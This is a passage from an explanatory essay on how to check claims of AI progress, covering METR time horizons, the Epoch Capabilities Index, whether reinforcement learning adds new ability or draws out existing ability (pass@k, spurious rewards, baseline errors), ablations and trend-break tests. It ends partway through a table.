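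Testing models on new tasks is another way to check the trend. When METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 in January, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days. However, METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them, so the two results are only partly independent.

### METR's November 2026 update

By the autumn METR needed harder tasks, and some of the new ones also leave more room for scores to rise. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The score has no obvious maximum because participants can always try to save more time. Another task drew on a set of conceptual arguments rated for quality.

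Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on an enlarged suite on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The older doubling time of 196 days gives an increase of about 3.6 times each year. The sixth check covers whether the rate of progress has really changed.

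Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. This matters because much of AI research is choosing what to work on, and no program can check that choice.

The zero for useful tests is itself an all-or-nothing score. On a graded scale, METR rated models' designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably clear this bar and still not be useful enough for METR to adopt. A forecaster who counted only useful designs would see no progress, but judging by the ratings, useful ones may not be far off. The ratings are coarse, though, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to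 establish.

### What a point on the Epoch index means

Epoch AI can keep the Epoch Capabilities Index from saturating by adding harder benchmarks when models master the old ones. This requires a common scale, which Epoch AI constructs with item response theory, a method that estimates the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer model scores 73%. With a slope of 0.1, the index formula puts the newer model 10 points higher, at 150 if the old one is at 140. The newer model also links the easy benchmark to a harder one with the same slope. It scores only 27% there, so the harder benchmark has a difficulty of 160. If the latest model scores 50% on the harder benchmark, its capability is also 160, even though it was never tested on the easy one.

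In reality, nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand. A program starts by guessing each model's capability and each benchmark's slope and difficulty, works out the scores these guesses imply, and adjusts them until the implied scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The index's units are arbitrary because the implied scores stay the same if you add 10 points to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope.

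The shape of the curve is also an assumption, and it determines how much each gain counts. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as one from 88% to 95%. Another standard curve, 1 − e^(−eˣ), would make the first rise about 1.8 times as large as the second. The choice of curve seldom hides the general upward trend, but it can make a single release look like an unusually big jump.

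The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. Researchers design new tests around what current models can partly do. If the new tests cover a narrower or wider range of ability than the old ones, and the assumed curve fits them differently, the index can bend even if models keep improving at the same rate.

The apparent size of a jump in time horizon also depends on the scale. In Epoch AI's original conversion, five points on its index correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so linear growth on the index is exponential growth in hours. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If hours were the true scale of ability, that increase would exceed all previous AI progress combined. On the index, it would be a gain of six to seven points.

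Both measures have shown faster progress since 2024, but neither is an independent check on the other. Both assume logistic curves and depend heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI notes that the speedup it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted, and may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Agreement between the measures helps to rule out mistakes peculiar to one of them, such as errors in METR's task times, but not a bias they share.

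### From benchmarks to real work

Records of how people use models at work are more independent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
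|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to the selection of benchmark tasks, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ones.

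Naam's choice of an 80% success rate accounts for part of the discrepancy. OpenAI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 46% in the shorter band to 35% in the longer one. A curve of METR's type, fitted to these two October figures at the middle of each band, reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, close to his number, and 50% at a little over two hours. Two points support only a rough estimate, but it suggests that "AI can do 12-minute tasks" and "AI can do two-hour tasks" may describe the same data.

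Naam has responded to several criticisms, including that ECI may not be the right measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. His comparisons of the same models largely answer the criticism about Anthropic. The criticism of ECI is more serious, because he compares the internal data with horizons converted from ECI scores rather than horizons METR measured directly.

Impossible tasks are another possible explanation. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as getting a bad idea to work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%, however capable. The problem would matter much less if the threshold were 50%. METR's suite has largely avoided it because people have completed most of the tasks. For other requests, a forecaster would need to know how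 often skilled researchers succeed at them.

The two measures also differ in what counts as success. METR's tasks are self-contained, but a task from an OpenAI researcher may depend on a large body of existing code and on unstated expectations, and any human help counts against the agent. The researchers also choose what to delegate, so if they hand over harder work as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

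Newsroom America reports disagreement about how to interpret the gap. Naam's comparison is good evidence against treating a projected 27-hour horizon as the length of job that a company can safely leave to an agent, but much weaker evidence that progress has been slow. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. But agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). Unless the mix of tasks became easier, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in those seven months. That is consistent with both METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and a doubling time of six months.

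### How to run the check

Suppose a laboratory announces that its new model passes 90% of a set of 200 ten-step tasks, and that its previous model passed 35%. A forecaster can examine the jump in four stages:

1. **Rescore the results smoothly.** Ask for the accuracy of each step, the probability given to correct answers, or graded ratings, and include earlier models. If errors per step went from 20% to 10% to 1% at equal intervals, the last improvement was unusually large under the smoother score too. If they went from 40% to 20% to 10% to 5%, progress was steady and the jump in the pass rate is no evidence for the trend claim.
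2. **Look for a ceiling or a floor.** Count the tasks on which the two models differ. If only a handful separate them, or the longest tasks determine the result, treat the size of the gain as unknown. When a model passes nearly everything, record its ability as "at least this high".
3. **Try a fresh test.** Have people write new tasks after both models have finished training, and give them to both. If the new model's lead disappears, the original result probably reflected leaked questions or too much practice on one format, and the level claim fails. Include some tasks that need judgment, since a lead on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over.
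4. **Compare with field data.** Find out how often the same models finish real assignments, using the same success rate and the same definition of success, and estimate how many of the assignments a skilled person could have completed. If the model does much worse at work than on the test, limit the level claim to the kind of task in the test. Use changes in the field data over time to judge whether real work is improving at a similar rate.

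## Separating a new method from more compute and from ability already present

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and AI researchers soon treated the approach as a new paradigm. Reasoning models scored much higher than ordinary ones on mathematics and programming tests, which was good evidence that performance had improved. It is harder to judge whether the improvement came from a new method. The training may have made models more reliable at things they could already do. It also taught them to write much longer answers, which takes more inference compute and may have raised their scores.

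The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. In a popular version called GRPO, each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so it is hard to see how the method could teach a model to solve problems that it never solves by itself.

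### What a base model can do in many attempts

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it try each problem many times and measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, because 0.95⁶⁴ is about 0.04.

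Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80 of 100 problems and no chance on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60 of those 80 problems and no chance on the others.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 64 | 77% | 60% |

The two models' curves cross at about 27 attempts. The trained model can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't, and it can no longer solve 20 that the base model could, even though its single-attempt result looks like a breakthrough.

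Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using the same prompts for both. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

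Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems. The model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a school-level set and for five of six on the competition test AIME 2024. The programming results are hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. The base model also gave high probabilities to solutions written by the trained model, although this check covered only two problems.

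Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned something new from the stronger model.

How much pass@k matters in practice depends on whether the user can recognize a correct answer. An attacker who can test each attempted break-in on a copy of the target needs only one success in 64, so the base model may already be dangerous. A doctor who can't tell which of 64 diagnoses is right gets little from the base model but a lot from training that makes the first answer reliable. Even if reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, it can therefore raise the level of capability available to the doctor without raising it for the attacker.

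### Objections to the test

A model given many attempts at a problem can get it right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. Under this rule, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because its questions appeared after the base model's training data ended.

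The difference was small on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva. A language model with only 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but it might still favour the tidy style of a trained model. Yue and colleagues avoided that problem by reading solutions by hand, but they covered only a few dozen solved problems. Together, the two studies suggest that guessing inflates the base model's results on hard competition problems, but they don't show that guessing explains its results everywhere.

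Another reply is that the training was too short. ProRL, a 2025 paper, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even in a very large number of attempts. It suggested that earlier experiments may have stopped before the models began to explore. But according to Wen and colleagues, ProRL also reported some loss in pass@k.

With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure what was in the original training data. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace one string of letters with another, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and the reward depended only on the final letter and the output format. Solving the harder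 problems one step at a time would have exceeded the length limit, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts.

The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It first got better at the individual steps and then learned to combine them, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". A simpler method, which trains the model to imitate its own successful solutions, improved faster at first but levelled off because it also copied invalid shortcuts in those solutions. A real language model, Qwen3-4B, similarly learned to simplify logic circuits in ways that it rarely managed in 1,024 attempts before training.

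By late 2026 researchers had good evidence on both sides of the question of whether training gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the question has no general answer because the result depends on what the base model can do. It proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each necessary step separately.

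| Base model before training | Likely effect of reinforcement learning | Sign in the pass@k curves |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes produces complete solutions | Makes them more frequent | Large gain at one attempt, little at many |
| Can do each step but hardly ever combines them | May teach the combination, if the model finds it at least occasionally | Gain at one attempt and at many |
| Can't do some of the steps | Probably little until other training supplies them | Little gain anywhere |

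Qu's experiments on small models support the condition in the middle row. Models that had mastered every step still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to then produce substantial gains.

The base model's quality may also determine how much reinforcement learning can add. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this with chess, using models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. A model's performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning was largely predictable from how well it had learned to predict human games beforehand. Reward also rose faster during reinforcement learning in models pretrained on more games. If the same holds for frontier models, forecasters shouldn't treat reinforcement learning as a source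 of progress independent of the training before it.

Nobody outside the companies can run these tests on the best current models, because the tests require the base models. For example, outsiders can't check whether the base model behind GPT-6.1 Sol would have found Sol's theorem about quantum algorithms in a million attempts.

### Gains from random rewards

If a model improves because it is rewarded for correct answers, it shouldn't improve when the rewards are random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model researchers often use for such experiments. They trained it with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

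| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as computer code, although it can't run the code, and this habit might explain the difference. Before training, 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that used code to over 90%.

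Writing code more often can explain only part of the 21.4-point gain. If accuracy stayed the same for answers with code and for answers without it, going from 65% to 90% code would raise the score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even writing code every time would add only 11.5 points.

A random reward can reinforce a habit because the training method, GRPO, limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer (clipping). Without clipping, the random pushes up and down would roughly cancel out, but clipping favours common behaviour over rare behaviour. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced this drift in a simple choice between two equally good options. GRPO came to favour whichever option had been more likely at the start, while an older training method showed no bias.

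Leaked test questions are another possible explanation. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. In Shao and colleagues' own results for AIME 2025, which the model can't have seen, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

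Leaks can't be the whole explanation either, since later work found such gains in other models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a partly finished OLMo-2 model on random text accompanied by an instruction to solve a maths problem, with rewards decided by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different when the same random text came without the instruction. The model presumably already knew how to solve the problems, since neither the text nor the rewards contained any mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* still describes the cause of these gains as an open question.

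Forecasters can use random rewards as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this control, along with tests on several model families. By this standard, only about 8 of the 29 points gained on MATH-500 depended on the model learning which answers were right.

### Weak baselines and noisy tests

Even the smaller figure depends on the score before training. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the starting scores in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with scores from official releases and standardized tests. It reports that most of the papers underestimated the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Spurious Rewards* started from about 49% on MATH-500, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and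 colleagues, 2025) had measured 64.3%, and two other papers also had about 64%.

With 64.3% as the baseline, the gain from random rewards falls from 21 points to between 6 and 7, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29 points to about 14. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from learning to answer in the format the test expected, which better prompts and settings could have achieved without training. But better settings might also have raised the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this because, as far as they knew, the trained models hadn't been released. A reader who raised the point concluded that the papers hadn't given enough evidence for their claims, which is fairer than calling the claims false.

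Chance also affects benchmark scores. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated tests with different random seeds, they found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across nine models and three benchmarks. Running the same model on different hardware changed some scores by up to 8 points.

They then retested many models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. One group of models all started from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1. That starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Open-RS2, one of three related models whose developers had reported large gains, scored 31.3%. This 2.6-point gain could easily be luck, because its uncertainty is about 3 points. DeepScaleR scored 37.0%, a gain about three times its uncertainty, and also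 beat the starting model on AIME 2025. It was the only model in the group with robust gains across the benchmarks.

DeepScaleR also shows how pass@k can separate reliability from new ability. On AIME 2024, its lead over the starting model fell from 9.0 points at one attempt to 0.2 at ten. On the newer AIME 2025 questions, the lead fell from 4.4 points to 2.2. The AIME 2024 gain therefore looks almost entirely like better reliability, but some of the AIME 2025 gain could be new ability.

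Reinforcement learning did better when it started from ordinary base models. It raised one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which learned partly from example answers, scored 82.9%. Only one model trained with reinforcement learning, Open Reasoner Zero, consistently beat its instruction-tuned counterpart by a wide margin. These reruns are a good reason to distrust small gains that academic groups announced in early 2025. They are much weaker evidence about frontier models, because they covered only small open models and companies can spend far more on training.

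### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Researchers can also test a claim about what caused a result with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part of a system at a time. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million parameters. Sapient said the model's design imitates the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. The model reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

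The organization that runs the benchmark tested the model on hidden puzzles and then took it apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, which wasn't a record but was impressive for such a small model. The ablations gave a very different picture of the cause from the one in the announcement:

- **The two modules.** An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about 5 points, without any tuning. The original design also used more compute, which may explain part of the remaining difference.
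- **The refinement loop.** The system feeds its answer back into itself and improves it. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training.
- **Training on the test puzzles.** The system trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will face, though not on their answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%.
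- **Altered copies.** The system also trains on rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of each puzzle. Sapient used 1,000 per puzzle, but 300 worked almost as well.

The third finding is that the model learns a separate label for each puzzle and can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't seen in training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found the same dependence in a successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, whose accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the labels with blank or random ones. The 32% is therefore the score of a procedure that trains on each set of puzzles, and forecasters shouldn't read it as a measure of the broader ability to reason about an unfamiliar puzzle on sight.

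The claim that the gains came from the brain-like design failed, but the refinement loop was worth pursuing. The Tiny Recursive Model built on it and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, according to ARC Prize's review of its 2025 contest. Some of that score came from inference compute, since *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* attributes almost 11 points to voting over 1,000 attempts. A forecaster who believed the announcement would have expected the improvement to come from better planning modules, and dismissing the whole system after the ablation would have meant missing it altogether.

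### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

Forecasters often have to divide progress between better algorithms and more training compute. They commonly express an algorithm's benefit as effective compute, the amount of compute the older method would need for the same result. If the old method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a score and the new one needs 10²⁴, the new method multiplies effective compute by 10.

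In the simplest model, capability is C = A·T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as C/T, which credits algorithms with everything that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate technological progress from the growth that labour and capital leave unexplained. Any error in measuring capability or compute therefore ends up in the estimate of A, as does any rise in scores from better test prompts or leaked questions.

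The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that two of the most important advances helped much more at large scales: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Algorithms multiplied efficiency by tens of thousands for developers who kept increasing their compute along with the industry's leaders, but the gains for developers of small models were much closer to those from better hardware.

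Rerunning an old and a new method at equal compute can miss an advantage that grows with scale, because most outsiders can run only small comparisons. Suppose the two methods are equally good at 10¹⁸ operations, but each tenfold increase in compute with the new method is worth a twentyfold increase with the old one. The old method would then need 4 times as much compute to match the new one at 10²⁰ operations, and 64 times as much at 10²⁴. A university group that compared them fairly at 10¹⁸ would call the new method a reframing, even though it would be extremely valuable to a company working at larger scales. A tie at small scale counts against the new method only if its advantage doesn't grow with compute, which a forecaster can check by asking for results at three or four scales.

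Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress may slow substantially if compute stops growing, because developers would no longer reach the scales at which new ideas yield gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may instead have found algorithms that work at large scale because their compute was growing, and that with a fixed amount they might have looked for different ones. Past data fit both explanations, so forecasts that assume a chip shortage should allow for a wide range of algorithmic progress.

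### How much comes from longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of training. He compared a base model with a reasoning model at several answer lengths and drew a line through the reasoning model's scores. The distance from the base model's score up to the line is the benefit of training at a fixed answer length, and the rise along the line is the benefit of longer answers.

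In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimates that on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, training raised scores by 6 points and answers up to 30 times as long raised them by another 28, or 82% of the gain. On two other benchmarks, longer answers accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. Ord concludes that progress will be slower than many people expected, because further gains will depend on running costs that can't keep multiplying.

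The split helps predict costs, but it doesn't fairly divide credit between the training and the compute. As Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the model to use a long answer well. A base model allowed to write 30 times as much would probably waste most of the extra length, so the 28 points required both.

A better comparison would give the older model the same compute in a form it can use, such as 30 separate attempts and a way to choose between them. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that the rising scores in OpenAI's early chart for o1 were hard to tell apart from what brute-force sampling would produce, though he guessed that o1 did better than that.

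In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a model may use more compute simply because it is doing a bigger job. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. A model that does a one-hour task for $5 costs 5% as much as the person. If its successor does a ten-hour task for $50, it still costs 5% as much. Compute per task has risen tenfold, but nothing prevents the same step from happening again. If the successor instead spends $80 on a one-hour task that the older model couldn't do, it costs 80% as much as the person, and that step can't be repeated without the model costing more than the person.

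Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrates this with invented data, so it is an informed guess. Ord's figures come from real tests, but those tests use fixed exam questions, so the person's cost stays the same and any increase in compute raises the share. They can both be right, Ord about exams and Greenblatt about longer tasks. A reader of Greenblatt's post proposed checking whether the cost of inference is doubling faster than the time horizon. If it is, the gains are becoming more expensive relative to human work.

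### What a failed attribution claim does to a forecast

If the advertised method did not cause the gain, the forecaster should keep any capability level that passed the earlier checks but replace the forecast of future growth, because how long progress can continue depends on the actual cause.

| Actual cause | What limits further gains | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | What the base model can already do | Treat as a one-off gain, which may recur with better base models |
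| More inference compute | The value of the task, or the cost of a person doing it | Extend the gains only until the cost reaches that limit |
| More training compute | Money, chips and electricity | Add nothing if the past trend already includes this growth |
| Another part of the system | Often unknown | Follow that part's progress instead |

Even if training only elicits ability a model already has, there can still be room for large gains. In Yue and colleagues' tests of six training algorithms, the trained models' score on one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score when it was given 256 attempts. Lucky guesses may explain some of that gap, but a better algorithm could close part of it without adding any new ability.

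The limit on growth from inference compute is easy to calculate once someone has measured the costs. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon has required tripling the models' cost relative to a person's, and the models now cost 3% as much as a person. Three more doublings would bring the cost to 81%, and a fourth would make the models more expensive than the person. At one doubling every four months, that leaves about a year of growth at the old rate, plus whatever cheaper computing adds. But if the cost has stayed at 3% throughout, this limit gives the forecaster no reason to predict a slowdown. The same calculation can help estimate how long the faster rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024 can last, to the extent that reasoning models caused it.

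## Testing whether the trend has changed

A new model can pass all five earlier checks and still be no better than the existing trend predicted. The sixth check therefore compares the model's score with a forecast for its release date, in five steps:

1. Before looking at the new score, choose the measure, the models that define the trend and the shape of the curve.
2. Read off the score the trend predicts for the new model's release date.
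3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The difference is the residual.
4. Divide the residual by the slope of the trend, which gives the time gained.
5. Check whether the actual score lies inside the prediction interval, the range in which a new model would usually fall if the trend hadn't changed.

### From points to weeks

In Epoch AI's data, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150. GPT-5.5 Pro, released 259 days later on 23 April 2026, scored 161.7.

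- Predicted score: 150 + 14 × 259/365 ≈ 159.9
- Residual: 161.7 − 159.9 = 1.8 points
- Time gained: 1.8/14 ≈ 0.13 years, or between six and seven weeks

Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on that date runs from 157.2 to 164.8. It allows for errors in the scores and the usual scatter of models around the line. A new record-holder could be up to 11 weeks behind the trend or 17 weeks ahead without being unusual. GPT-5.5 Pro is well inside that range, so its score gives little reason to think progress has sped up.

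Starting from GPT-5 works because GPT-5 lies almost exactly on Epoch AI's fitted line. GPT-5 Pro, released two months later, lies about two points below the line, and starting from there would make GPT-5.5 Pro look 14 weeks early. Using the line itself is safer. It predicts 160.1, which gives a lead of about six weeks.

GPT-5.5 Pro is one of the 13 models Epoch AI used to fit the line, and including it moved the line closer to its own score, so even this isn't quite a forecast. A line fitted to only the 11 earlier record-holders has a slope of 13.4 points a year and predicts 159.4, which puts GPT-5.5 Pro nine weeks ahead. Its score would still be inside an interval as wide as Epoch AI's.

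A score inside the interval is only weak evidence that the trend has stayed the same, though, because real changes take time to show. If the slope had doubled on 9 June 2026, the last date in Epoch AI's fit, typical record-setting models would still have scored inside the interval until about mid-November. If it had risen by only 40%, they would have done so for well over a year. A forecaster can notice smaller changes sooner by looking at several models together, because a run of record-holders above the trend line is stronger evidence than any one of them. Even if the trend never changes, about one record-holder in 20 will score above the interval.

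GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, is a harder case. Its reported score is 174, but Epoch AI's trend data end on 1 September, so a forecaster should confirm the score in Epoch AI's own records before relying on it. Comparing the score with the trend also requires that the scale stayed the same. It had as of early December, when the reference scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were unchanged.

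Smaller shifts happen because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier trend analysis and 153.1 in the September data. At its current slope, the trend takes more than three weeks to rise by that much, so the new score and the trend should come from the same version of the index. The scoring rules can also change. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI now uses each model's best result across its different settings, which could raise a score without any change in the model.

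If 174 is right, the score is 5.7 points above the 168.3 predicted for 19 November and nearly five months ahead of the trend. It is just inside the interval of 164.7 to 174.4. A doubling of the slope in June would have led to about this score, but one unusually good model on the old trend could also have reached it.

### Which curve predicts best

The calculation above assumes that the trend is a straight line. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested that assumption on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2.

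Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Two allowed an abrupt change, one between reasoning models and other models, and the other at whatever date fitted best. The other five sped up gradually, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. The main criterion was the root mean square error of predictions up to six months ahead, which penalizes large misses. For example, errors of 0 and 4 points give a root mean square error of 2.8, compared with 2.0 for two errors of 2 points.

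On all the measures except WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's later ECI data allow a rough comparison of the two effects. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models. This one-off gain was worth about nine months of progress at the old rate, far too little to count as a discontinuity. The slope rose from about 6 points a year to about 14, and within eight months the faster improvement had added more than the original jump.

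Several of the curves that speed up gradually predicted almost as well as two straight lines, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The study gives stronger evidence for an acceleration than for two straight lines. The choice of curve makes little difference to a six-month forecast, but over several years a straight line and a hyperbola give very different forecasts.

The date of the change is also uncertain. The earlier analysis, which Epoch AI summarized as a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year, put the break in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It put the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with an acceleration of only 40%. Epoch AI had therefore already connected the speedup with reasoning models when it tested a split between them and other models, and cross-validation can't remove that hindsight. Companies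 also expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same few months, so the split doesn't show which of these changes was responsible.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best. This may be because models taking the benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If so, the acceleration is narrower than the ECI suggests. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in slope.

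### Finding a speedup that isn't there

Choosing the date of the break after seeing the data is probably the easiest way to find a false acceleration. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for three record-holders at a time: o1-mini at the start, Claude Fable 5 at the end, and a model in between where the analyst places the break.

| Model at the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Apparent speedup |
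|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 14.8 | 15.0 | Almost none |

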